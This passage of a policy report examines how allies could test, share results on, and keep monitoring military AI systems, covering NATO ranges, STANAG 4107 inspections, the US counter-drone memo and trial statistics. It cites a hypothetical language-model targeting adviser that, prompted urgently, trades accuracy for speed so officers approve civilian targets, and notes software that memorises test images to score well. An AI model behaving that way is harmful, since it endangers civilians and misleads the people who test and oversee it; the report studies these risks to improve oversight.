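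None of these proposals gives one state a right to inspect another's tests. More broadly, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) write in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that the details of how to implement regulation are "consistently missing" from the debate. SIPRI (2026) found it difficult even to establish how the states it studied were applying their own commitments when they bought military AI.

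Most of the advice is also for states that develop their own systems, but Argüello (2026) expects most states to buy or license military AI. A buyer cannot plan tests from the start of design. SIPRI concludes that procurement authorities need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and a small army could build that capacity more cheaply if its allies used the same methods.

### Principles, methods, data and pass marks

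States can agree on testing at four levels, and diplomats can easily mistake agreement at one level for agreement at another. The command that calls off a drone's attack shows how they differ:

- A principle: operators must be able to call off an attack.
- A method: testers send abort commands at set distances, with and without jamming, and count any command that takes more than two seconds as a failure.
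- Shared test data: each ally hands over a log of every trial, with the distance, the jamming and the result.
- A pass mark: no ally uses the drone if more than one command in a thousand fails.

Principles achieve the least, because two armies can both promise reliable systems but test them differently, and they may not even mean the same thing by the words. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that American and Chinese experts had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions. Experts in a separate US–Chinese dialogue found they needed two parallel lists of terms, and Brookings published the American one as *Glossary of Artificial Intelligence Terms*. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, notes that the vocabularies of civilian standards bodies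 also overlap only partly, which makes test results hard to compare across borders.

Common methods would solve most of this problem, because every ally would report error rates for the same types of object, light and terrain, and allies would give up only a little secrecy. The European Defence Agency already wants tests across the EU to follow the same procedures, according to ASDNews' *EDA Coordinates Efforts to Develop Military Testing in the Era of AI* (2024). Such agreement takes work even within one government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for a standard framework within the US defence department.

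Sharing test data would achieve much more. Suppose five allies each run 600 independent trials of the lorry software without a mistake. By the formula for error-free trials, each ally alone can rule out an error rate above about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. If they pool their 3,000 trials, they can rule out a rate above about 0.1%. Without sharing, each ally would have to run about 3,000 trials to learn as much, or 15,000 in total.

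The sum works only if all five tested the same version of the software and counted mistakes in the same way, so allies need common methods before they can pool data. The sum also reflects the mix of conditions they tested. If only one ally tried the software in snow, the evidence for snow still comes from 600 trials. Allies also need compatible file formats, which can take years of work. *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (Scher, 2026) reports that the United States and Britain signed a declaration on common data standards for counter-drone equipment in March 2026. The declaration covers formats but not test results.

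A common pass mark would save the most duplicated effort, since an ally could accept a system based on a single verdict, but it is also the hardest to negotiate. The former US official recalled a discussion of error rates in which a Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether the cost was one dead American. He may have been joking. ITU has considered building a "quality index" to decide when a civilian AI system is good enough to use, but the index would differ from one use to the next.

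Fixed limits suit an abort link but not target recognition, so common test methods and confidential data exchange would serve allies better than more principles or a general pass mark. The white paper mostly sets out principles and outlines a few methods. That was a considerable achievement among rivals, but allies that plan to rely on one another's tests need more.

### Can general practices stop weak tests?

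None of the 22 practices sets a numerical requirement. A state could test the lorry drone 60 times on a sunny range, consult a lawyer, publish its doctrine and say that it had followed the practices. Even if the drone made no mistakes, 60 trials would rule out only error rates above about 5%. Claiming to have followed international practice might then make the drone seem safer than the evidence shows.

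Richard and colleagues warn that an AI agent's test results can satisfy every process requirement and still not support conclusions about how the agent will behave in the field. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls general benchmarks a weak substitute for evaluating what a system does in use, and accuses promoters of AI of using them to display broad capability. Even a specialised benchmark's results depend on whose situation the testers chose. Callahan reports that language models in a foreign-policy test were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. Testers who had asked for advice to only one country would have missed the difference.

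A loose standard for testing can be better than none, because it gives an ally a list of questions to ask. A state that never considered jamming, for example, has to admit it or invent an answer. This depends on the ally being able to see the answers. Rivals will not open their files to each other, so between them general practices can do little more than encourage good habits.

Allies can go further by asking for an assurance case, the format that Richard and colleagues use. A state sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why that evidence applies to the system in service. It might claim that the drone wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred civilian lorries by day, supply the trial results, and explain why the lorries on its range resemble those in the planned area of operations. An ally with different roads can accept the claim and the evidence but reject the argument.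 The weak test of 60 trials would fail as evidence because it cannot support a claim of fewer than one in a hundred.

### Secrecy and the speed of change

More detailed test practices can reveal a weapon's limits to an enemy, as the conditions on its use can. Publishing test scenes also makes it easier for a manufacturer to cheat or mislead itself, because software that has memorized the test images will score well on them and may fail on anything new.

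Allies can reduce both risks by publishing how to calculate an error rate and how many trials to run, while keeping the results within the alliance and showing the test pictures only to the testers. They would have to replace some pictures after each round, because a company that sells to several armies could learn what the pictures contain over repeated tests. A spy could still steal the results, so allies would probably withhold information about the worst weaknesses of their most valuable systems.

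Detailed rules also become outdated quickly, and general ones may not stay current much longer. The white paper's practice on generative AI mentions fine-tuning and document retrieval, which were the main concerns in 2024. It does not mention AI agents, and the Pentagon announced its Agent Network 18 months later. The white paper's practice on systems that keep learning in service covers only some of the problems that agents pose for testers.

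The usual approach is to keep the general practices stable and put the technical detail in annexes that experts revise on fixed dates. Richard and colleagues recommend something similar for test evidence, with defined conditions for its expiry and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. An annex on language models might lapse after a year unless the allies renewed it, which would be less dangerous than leaving an obsolete test in force. Allies would have to pay people to keep the annexes current, as they already do for other military equipment through NATO's standards bodies.

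## Shared test sites, standards and acceptance of one another's results

NATO's standards bodies also run the closest thing allies have to a working system of mutual acceptance, although it covers factory inspections, not AI. Pentagon officials have wanted something similar for software. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, who then directed the department's work on responsible AI, told a conference that if an ally certified a model through a process aligned with the American one, "we may not have to run it through our process". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reported the remark. Allies have not published any agreement to accept one another's certifications of military AI.

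### How one state's test could serve another

Suppose Finland has tested a system that defends airfields against drones. Its software tells hostile drones from birds and light aircraft, then sends up a small interceptor. Italy wants to buy it and to rely on the Finnish results. Mutual acceptance would take five steps:

1. The two states agree on a test method before the trials. They define a false alarm, list the kinds of harmless object to fly past, and fix the number of trials and the types of jamming.
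2. They accredit the tester. A body that both states trust checks the range's instruments, the skill of its staff and its independence from the manufacturer.
3. Finland hands over an evidence file with the exact software version, the log of every trial and all the failures. A bare certificate would give Italy nothing to examine.
4. Finland states the operating conditions, for example winter weather, flat forest and very few civilian drones.
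5. Italy checks whatever the Finnish trials left open, connects the system to its own radars, carries out its own legal review and decides whether to buy.

The saving can be large. If the Finnish range recorded no false alarms in 1,500 independent passes by harmless objects, the formula for error-free trials rules out a false-alarm rate above about 0.2%. The Finns never tested hobby drones, which people fly at a beach near the Italian airfield, so that figure does not cover them. Italy could fly just 300 trials of its own with hobby drones and, if none caused a false alarm, rule out a rate above 1% for that group. If hobby drones make up a tenth of the harmless traffic, the overall rate is then at most 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.28%.

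The arithmetic depends on the fourth step. If Finland had reported only "no false alarms in 1,500 trials", Italian officers would have had no reason to consider the beach.

### Factory inspections under STANAG 4107

A state that buys shells abroad cannot easily inspect the welds inside them once they arrive. Under STANAG 4107, a NATO standardisation agreement, it can ask the producing country's government to send inspectors during production. NATO's *AQAP-4107* (2018) limits such requests to cases where the buyer could not satisfactorily verify quality after delivery. NATO issued a new edition in June 2025 but said the nature of the agreement had not changed.

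The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Якість товарів, робіт і послуг оборонного призначення. Взаємне державне гарантування якості* (2025) reproduces the current procedure for mutual government quality assurance in English. The buying state identifies the contract's risks, scores each one by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, and sends the scores with its request. The inspecting state can accept the request in full or in part, or refuse it, for instance because it lacks inspectors with the right skills. Its inspectors then plan and carry out checks based on the risks, and keep records that the buyer can ask to see. They must warn the buyer at once about serious deficiencies and send a closing report even if nobody asks for one. If the two states disagree about the service, their national representatives on a NATO working group try to settle the dispute.

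States normally charge nothing for inspections under the agreement, although they can negotiate a fee if the costs are unusually high. They are not liable for defects found later, but they must help investigate them, and the manufacturer remains responsible for its product. The buyer may also visit the factory. Contracts include NATO's common quality requirements, so inspectors in different countries work from the same text. The US procurement rule *Foreign governments* requires American departments to follow the agreement when they ask another member for this service, although the United States ratified it with reservations.

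The agreement probably works mainly because governments promised little. Inspectors do not accept the product on the buyer's behalf or certify it as, for example, airworthy, and the buyer and the manufacturer remain responsible for meeting legal requirements. A government can therefore rely on a foreign inspector's findings and still make all its own decisions.

Most of the five steps have a counterpart here. The common quality requirements supply the method, members must train their inspectors and confirm their competence, the records form an evidence file, and the buyer makes the final decision. Operating conditions play almost no part, because a weld that is sound in Finland is also sound in Italy, but for AI they would be the hardest part to write.

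A factory inspector also checks whether each shell matches the approved design. Copies of software match one another almost automatically, so the remaining doubt is whether the software has learned to do its job well enough where the buyer will use it. If buyers wrote the trials into the contract, inspectors could confirm that the manufacturer flew 3,000 harmless objects past the system, counted the false alarms honestly and delivered the version it had tested, but they could not tell Italy whether the result was good enough.

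Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, adopted the procedure as a military standard in October 2025, but NATO reserves the inspection service for its members and agencies. NATO recommends that members base their arrangements with other countries on the same procedure, which would suit partners such as Australia and Japan.

### What NATO has built for AI

In 2021 NATO's members endorsed six principles for responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle calls for testing each system within well-defined uses throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification procedures. That wording leaves each member free to certify systems by its own rules.

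NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to turn the principles into something project teams could use. Each member country nominates one person. The board's main task was to write a certification standard. NATO said beforehand that this would be a process standard, covering how teams work rather than how well their systems must perform. Project leaders in NATO's own bodies would assess themselves, and the standard would be optional for national governments. The board began drafting on 7 February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year, according to *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), a notice from NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future forces.

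There is no public sign that the board has issued the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of official slides from May 2024, listed standards and toolkits among the board's tasks but named none that were finished. Johnson said that the Pentagon and NATO had adapted the American checklist for responsible AI to NATO's principles, but NATO has not published the result. In July 2024, NATO's revised AI strategy still listed the main elements of an alliance-wide testing system among its goals.

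#### A year for testing

NATO's heads of state and government made speed the priority in June 2025, when they endorsed the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025). They aimed to bring new products into service generally within 24 months, and to finish testing and integration within 12 months of finding a possible product. They agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks" to meet these targets. They also undertook to speed up recognition of one another's certification standards, on a voluntary basis.

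Whether a year is long enough depends on what the product does. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 error-free trials, or about eight a day for a year. Ruling out an error rate above 1% for the lorry drone in all 72 combinations of conditions would take 59 a day, with no time set aside for connecting the system to anything else. The plan mentions incremental testing, so an army could approve a product for a few conditions first and add others later. That would be a sensible way to meet the deadline if commanders respected the limits in the meantime.

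#### Test ranges and badges

The plan also launched pilot "innovation ranges", permanent sites where companies test products in conditions close to real operations. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* lists six host countries: Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted five established ranges in mid-2026, and NATO (2026) still described the scheme as a pilot in July 2026.

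Latvia is furthest ahead, with five test campaigns planned at its Sēlija training area in 2026. Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, tested drones and counter-drone systems at the first one in March. The testers are adapting a civilian method from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment. Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia have been working out which of the method's scenarios fit military needs and where to add to them.

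Products that do well are to receive a NATO Innovation Badge. UK Defence Journal reports that states often buy counter-drone systems on the strength of manufacturers' demonstrations because they have no reliable common way to compare them. A senior NATO official described the badge to the outlet as an assurance from a trusted party that a system performs as stated, "not a certification". The badge covers only the configuration tested, and members were still negotiating how large an update would require a new test. Observers from the other ranges are expected to attend each trial to keep the methods consistent.

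This is the closest NATO has come to mutual acceptance for systems that use AI. A common method for the ranges is being prepared, and the observers partly serve the purpose of accreditation. The public accounts do not make clear whether a buyer will see the evidence file or only the badge. A badge without the false-alarm figures and test conditions would be of little use to the Italian airfield. NATO planned the first awards for September 2026, but none had become public by early December.

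#### The October 2026 trials in Latvia

In October 2026, NATO and Latvia held three sets of trials in parallel at the Ādaži base and at Sēlija, covering military networks, counter-drone defence and targeting. Nearly 100 companies from more than 20 countries took part, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026). The closing demonstration, FUSE, drew people from more than 30 countries on 29 and 30 October, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*.

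The organisers mostly wanted to know whether equipment from different countries could work as a single system. In one test they tried to intercept a drone flying from Lithuania into Latvia, according to bb.lv's *Дроны-перехватчики уже дежурят на границе Латвии* (2026). NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* (2026) states that the counter-drone series aims to make allied systems compatible, quick and matched to actual threats. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists secure and resilient communications and faster decisions as aims of the network experiment.

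The targeting project, Next Generation Targeting, raises the most serious legal questions. Its software would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000 and cut the time from information to decision by more than half. NATO Allied Command Transformation also plans to feed rules of engagement and "legal thresholds" into the system, and promises that human judgment will remain the final authority. Testers could include hospitals, schools and ambulances among the 10,000 candidates and count how many reach the list, but the published aims of the trials do not include such a test. The project is also meant to let smaller staffs check more targets, which leaves less time for each one. A trial that scored only speed would reward a team for approving the list without reading it.

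Armies can connect their systems through a shared data format or through AI that translates between them, and the two methods need different tests. In August 2026, at an exercise in Latvia with 650 people from 24 countries, engineers connected radars, jammers and command systems through SAPIENT, a British data format that NATO is turning into a standard. It had already linked more than 70 systems in earlier trials, according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*. At FUSE, NATO tried using AI to connect incompatible command systems instead of relying on standards, according to Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*. Testers can check a fixed format message by message. An AI translator might turn "unidentified aircraft" into "hostile aircraft" once in ten thousand messages, so testers would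 have to measure its error rate and retest it separately.

### AUKUS trials and paid use of foreign ranges

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has tried out AI and autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea. In one case the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft, according to *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. Such a trial shows whether an algorithm works on that aircraft, but not whether a crew could lawfully act on its output. The article does not mention any legal test.

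The three countries also belong, with Canada and New Zealand, to an older programme for sharing test sites. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, adds that the United States had separate test agreements with eleven countries. These let one state pay to use another's range for a particular test, run trials jointly, or post staff at the foreign site. Stanley-Lockman argues that allies can start testing AI this way much sooner than they could agree on a budget for a joint range. Testing abroad also produces better evidence, because software that performs predictably on an unfamiliar range is less likely to have learned the peculiarities of its home range.

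| Arrangement | What it examines | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles, 2021 | Nothing directly; they are a political commitment | Lawfulness is a principle, without a test |
| Review board's certification standard | How project teams work | Intended to cover international law; not published |
| Rapid Adoption Action Plan, 2025 | Sets deadlines for testing and buying | General reference to international law |
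| Innovation ranges and badges | Performance, maturity, security and compatibility | No test announced |
| Latvian trials, October 2026 | Compatibility, resilience and speed | No test announced |
| AUKUS trials | Performance of AI on different platforms | No test announced |

The last column is less worrying than it looks, because national lawyers are supposed to review weapons regardless of what happens in range tests. Shooting at an unmanned drone also raises fewer problems of distinction than searching for lorries to attack, and IHL's rules on attack apply only in armed conflict. The head of Latvia's armed forces said that interceptor drones are already deployed to guard several points along the border. In peacetime, national and aviation law govern their use there.

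A system that mistakes a light aircraft for a drone could kill the pilot, and falling wreckage could hit people below. The test ranges could collect much of the evidence lawyers need at little extra cost by recording false alarms for each type of object and mapping where debris lands.

### The American counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to accept its own earlier results on counter-drone weapons more readily. The department's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, sets out the main rules:

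- Officials must use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions.
- The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish a required legal review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and must share it with other parts of the department.
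- Officials may grant interim or conditional approval when testing points to a low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who refuses a request must give reasons to a central task force. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the secretary's office.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November, which mainly changed which lawyers receive the completed reviews. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must also record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

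The rule on safety reviews is sound. If the Army has established that an interceptor's warhead does not explode when its crate is dropped, the Navy learns nothing by repeating the test. Ten days may be enough for lawyers to read a good file. This period begins only when they have the information they need, so they can still insist on any trials that are missing, if they are willing to have the delay recorded.

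Inside one military, all the lawyers apply the same national law, and one secretary can order the Navy to accept the Army's test results and settle any dispute. Allies have no common superior, so they would have to define a material change in advance, because a Finnish official and an Italian one may disagree about whether a new camera counts. They could share legal reviews as evidence, but each state would still need its own. Allies would also meet the "same use" condition less often. Two bases in Texas may be much alike, but a base in Texas and a Latvian border post differ in weather, radio traffic and the aircraft overhead.

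American officials must justify refusing a system, but the announced rules do not require a similar explanation for approving one. The resulting pressure to approve is a further problem for allies. A government may choose that trade-off for its own bases, where a drone attack might kill more people than a faulty interceptor would, but an ally that accepts the approval also accepts a trade-off it did not choose. The evidence file should therefore show whether an approval was full, interim or conditional, and what testing was unfinished.

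### Identical software on two allies' computers

Software may behave differently after delivery even if the file is complete and the conditions match, because its behaviour also depends on the computer it runs on.

Computers round their numbers, so the order of a sum can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits, for example, rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real machines keep many more digits, but a language model does billions of sums, and a server that handles several requests together may do them in a different order depending on how many arrive. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too.

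The Eurasia Review article cites an experiment that the company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Researchers sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times, on a setting that always picks the highest-scoring word, and got 80 different answers. After they changed the software so that the grouping of requests no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers matched. Different wording is usually harmless in ordinary texts like these. In a weapon, the variation would matter mainly in borderline cases, such as when the launch threshold is 0.900 and one computer calculates 0.9001 while another calculates 0.8999.

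Timing is probably the greater danger. In the article's hypothetical example, two allied drones must each receive a verification result before they recommend passing on a sensor track. One gets the result in time. The other's processor is busier or hotter and runs more slowly, so the drone reaches its time limit and follows a fallback rule. If the rule is to hold the track or ask a person, the result is a delay of a few seconds. If the rule lets the drone treat the track as verified, the same approved software skips a safety check on one ally's hardware but not on the other's. The article presents this as a foreseeable engineering risk and does not claim that it has happened in an exercise.

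It proposes that NATO and AUKUS test for equivalent behaviour. Testers would first record everything that might affect behaviour: the versions of the model and drivers, the numerical precision, the permissions and the fallback rules. Precision can matter because compression made small models propose fewer lawful plans in the *WARBENCH* tests. Testers would then replay the same mission data on each ally's computers while overloading the processor, limiting its power or delaying the model's tools, first one at a time and then together.

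The computers would have to agree on the properties that matter, above all that a system never gains permission to act because a check arrived late. They would not need to produce identical sentences. Allies could keep different rules of engagement, since the test only determines whether each computer follows its own state's rules.

As a cheap last check for the Italian airfield, Italy could replay the recordings of all 1,500 Finnish passes on its own computers, under heavy load and in high heat. If no false alarm appeared, the 0.2% limit would hold for the Italian computers under those stresses, without new flights. The replay would not test Italian radars, which produce different signals, so some live trials would still be necessary.

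Computers can agree and still be wrong. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input more often than expected by chance. Two copies of the same model should share even more of their mistakes. An equivalence test, which checks that a model behaves the same on two allies' computers, can therefore support applying one ally's test results to the other's system, but it will not reveal a fault that the original tests missed, because both systems will have it.

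Running a test for another state may require less trust than sending it the data. The recordings show what a Finnish radar can and cannot see, so Finland may not want to send them abroad. Italy could instead send one of its computers to the Finnish range, let the testers run the replay there, and take home the list of differences. Both states would still need permission from the supplier, which is often American, to record the software's exact settings.

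## Monitoring and retesting after a system enters service

A test result can go out of date after a system enters service. The Finnish and Italian computers would match only until one of them installed an update. The enemy might repaint the lorries that the drone hunts, or a unit might take the drone to a region where farmers drive old army trucks. Users may also find a fault that every earlier trial missed. An army that approves a system only once, before use, may not learn that its approval no longer holds.

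### Iterative Assessment

In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, proposes a way for armies to keep checking AI systems after they enter service. He begins with two invented cases. In the first, armed drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern in the region's traditional clothing confuses the recognition software when seen from one angle. The army had tested the drones on local clothing, but not from that angle. In the second, officers under pressure write urgent-sounding prompts to a targeting adviser built on a language model. The model then puts speed before accuracy, and the officers approve numerous civilian targets. They learn of the mistake a month later from a campaign group's report.

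Kwik thinks nobody in either case acted unreasonably. He objects that, over the month, the faults kept causing deaths after the army could have noticed them. He does not present his whole scheme as existing law, but he argues that the spirit of IHL obliges armies to prevent repeat incidents once they can know of a risk.

Under Iterative Review, the first of Kwik's two mechanisms, legal reviewers treat every approval as provisional. They collect data from operations without waiting for complaints, and any new restriction takes effect at once. In the clothing case, they would probably still find the drone lawful but could bar it from regions where people wear such patterns. In the adviser case, they could reasonably withdraw approval. Kwik concedes that the wording of Article 36 hardly supports a duty to keep reviewing after adoption. He also expects reviewers to need more than a month, so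 he adds a faster second mechanism for units in the field.

He calls this one Iterative Assessment in Deployment. Units find out what their strikes did to civilians and report it to neighbouring units, superiors and the legal reviewers. The software can do some of the recording, by logging every input it received and the output it gave, much as a flight recorder does. Commanders then change how they use the system. In the clothing case, a platoon commander might:

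- stop using the drone;
- send reconnaissance ahead and fly only where it finds no local civilians;
- keep the drone for defence against attacks in places with no civilians.

Kwik would accept any of these. He would not accept a commander only checking that nobody nearby wore distinctive clothes, because the reports show that the drone mistakes local civilians for fighters but not why. Until engineers find the cause, the commander should act on the broadest plausible explanation, which for the targeting adviser means suspending it. Even if engineers traced the adviser's fault to urgent wording, Kwik would keep it out of use until testers had tried it with other emotional cues, since a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation.

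### Would repeats really fall?

Kwik claims that first accidents may be unavoidable but that armies can greatly reduce repeat accidents. Both of his cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it. Whether the claim holds depends on what kind of faults a system has and how quickly anyone connects the accident reports.

Suppose one in ten people the drones encounter wears traditional dress, and three platoons each mistakenly kill one civilian who was wearing it. If dress has nothing to do with the errors, the chance that any one victim wore it is one in ten, so a platoon commander would think little of a single case. The chance that all three did is one in a thousand. An officer who reads all three reports can therefore act after the third death instead of at the end of the month. The pattern could still be a coincidence, because someone who compares 50 features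 of the victims has about a 5% chance of finding one that rare, but it is reason enough to restrict the drone and call in the engineers.

Reporting helps much less if the mistakes have many separate causes. Suppose two systems each misidentify 1% of targets. In the first, a single fault causes half the mistakes, so correcting it cuts the rate to 0.5%. The second has 1,000 faults, each of which causes one mistake per 100,000 targets. An army that finds and corrects 20 of them lowers the rate only to 0.98%. Kwik describes AI failures as unintuitive and the possible inputs as almost infinite, which suggests that some systems will be more like the second.

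Broad restrictions partly solve the problem, because a ban on flying near villages, for example, also covers faults that nobody has found. But if the commander shells the village instead, more civilians may die than the drone would have killed. Kwik's claim is convincing for common faults that every copy of the software shares, provided somebody discovers the first few deaths.

### Retest triggers

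The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what three senior officials approved. The weapon must be reviewed before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must also confirm that somebody will monitor changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use the weapon.

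The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles. It also excludes software that is not a weapon system, so adding a new language model to Maven would probably not trigger a review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when wartime changes are likely to come fastest.

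Kwik points out a further gap in rules of this kind. In both of his cases the system and its surroundings stayed the same, and only people's knowledge of the system changed, so a rule about changes would not have applied. A Belgian rule that he cites comes closer, since it sends a weapon back to the reviewers when relevant new information appears after their decision. Allies could combine the American and Belgian rules and add changes that affect operators:

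| Trigger | Example for the lorry drone | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition software | The developer retrains it on winter pictures | Replay stored tests, then run new trials where results differ |
| Connected equipment | A new camera or processor | Replay tests on the new equipment |
| Mission or targets | Troops want it to attack fuel tankers | Full trials and a new legal review |
| Place or season | A unit moves to another region | Trials with local vehicles |
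| Enemy behaviour | Lorries appear under painted netting | Red-team tests |
| Operators' role | Each operator checks 200 flags an hour instead of 20 | Joint test of operators and software |
| New finding | Three units report the same mistake | Restrict use at once, then investigate |
| Time | The approval reaches its expiry date | Renew it on current evidence |

The operators' role can change even if the software stays the same. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes an expected shift from people starting each action to AI starting it while people monitor. An army would learn little about how well its operators monitor from a trial in which the same operators approved every target.

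Expiry dates on approvals catch slow changes that nobody reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the American counter-drone memo already allows time-limited approvals, though mainly so that troops can start using a system before the paperwork is complete.

### Deciding whether an update is substantial

The 2023 directive sets no threshold for "substantially". According to its defence ministry, as quoted by Kwik, Britain reviews a weapon again when there is "any change" in its use or capability. Taken literally, that would require a new legal review for every software patch.

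The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, can require a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". *Update Opacity* (2026) describes an exception for systems that keep learning. The developer defines in advance which updates it will make and how far performance may shift, and the assessors judge that whole range at the start.

An army could do the same for the lorry drone. It might let the developer retrain the software on winter pictures, provided that the rate of wrong flags does not rise by more than half a percentage point for any type of civilian vehicle. When the new version arrives, testers would:

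1. Read the record of changes. A new font on the map screen cannot affect recognition, but retraining can change any answer, including those for summer scenes.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same stored pictures, which the developer has never seen.
3. Examine the pictures on which the versions disagree, and count the mistakes for each type of vehicle.
4. Compare the result with the agreed limits. If the update adds a target or removes a human check, they send it to the lawyers whatever the score.

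Suppose the store holds pictures of 10,000 different vehicles, and the old and new versions disagree on 60. The new version is right about 45 of these and wrong about 15, so it makes 30 fewer mistakes overall. But nine of its 15 new mistakes are on ambulances, and it repeats both of the old version's mistakes on them. It therefore wrongly flags 11 of the store's 200 ambulances (5.5%), while the old version flagged two (1%). The update is substantial even though overall accuracy improved, and the army should keep the old version until the developer fixes the fault.

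Testers should compare each update's error rate with that of the version officials last approved. If they compared it only with the previous update's, 20 updates that each added 0.1 percentage points would raise a 1% error rate to 3% without any single update exceeding the allowed increase.

All this requires a reliable record of changes. An American instruction in force since September 2026 tells software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires people to approve any AI-written change that affects safety. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied American software-buying rules to an imaginary targeting system and found the guidance on monitoring and renewed approval after purchase scattered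 across supplementary documents. The most useful of these, a White House budget memo, supports test data that the buyer controls, a way to return to an earlier version, and performance standards that each new version must meet.

### How long a doubled error rate can stay hidden

Stored pictures cannot show what the enemy has done since somebody took them, so an army also has to check results from the field. Suppose the drone's software wrongly flagged 1% of targets when the army approved it, and the true rate has since risen to 2%. Analysts check a random sample of flags. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled. The usual normal approximation gives the number of checks as

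*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

*p*₀ is 0.01 and *p*₁ is 0.02. The multiplier 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detecting a doubled error rate. The formula gives a sample of about 790 flags. The analysts should find about eight mistakes in that sample if the rate is still 1% and about 16 if it has doubled, and they would raise the alarm at 13.

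A staff that checks 100 flags a day would need eight days to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. If the software produces 1,000 flags a day, it will have produced about 80 more wrong flags by then than at the old rate. A staff that checks 20 flags a week would need about 40 weeks. Larger failures can be detected much sooner. If the rate jumps from 1% to 10%, 29 checks give the same 80% chance of detection when two mistakes trigger the alarm.

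Few cases are checked because someone has to establish what the target really was. Kwik cites research by the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, which found that the US military devotes too few resources to collecting data after strikes, that the data are often incomplete, and that the work is slow in places investigators cannot easily reach. Most assessments focus on whether the strike achieved its military purpose and rarely consider civilians.

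The cases that analysts can check are not a random sample. They will know most about strikes on open ground near their own lines and least about strikes in a town the enemy still holds, where mistakes are more likely to kill civilians. The checkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct flags as errors, a doubling of the true error rate from 1% to 2% raises the observed rate only from about 2% to 3%. Detecting that change takes roughly 1,420 checks, even if the checkers know their own error rate.

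A second team could check a random sample of the targets the software flags before the strikes, without seeing its confidence scores. This is quick, but the team sees only what the sensors show, so a civilian lorry that looks military may fool both the team and the software.

Weekly updates make the problem much worse. Twenty checks without a mistake rule out only an error rate above about 14%. Even at 100 checks a day, analysts would have only 700 checks of each version before the developer replaced it, too few to tell whether its error rate had doubled. They cannot simply add up the checks from several versions, because that assumes the updates did not change the error rate.

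According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), air traffic control organisations often simulate a change for several weeks without an incident before they put it into practice. An army whose drones are losing their radio links to a new kind of jamming cannot wait that long. It could release urgent fixes to radio links weekly, after automated tests, and release changes to target recognition every month or two.

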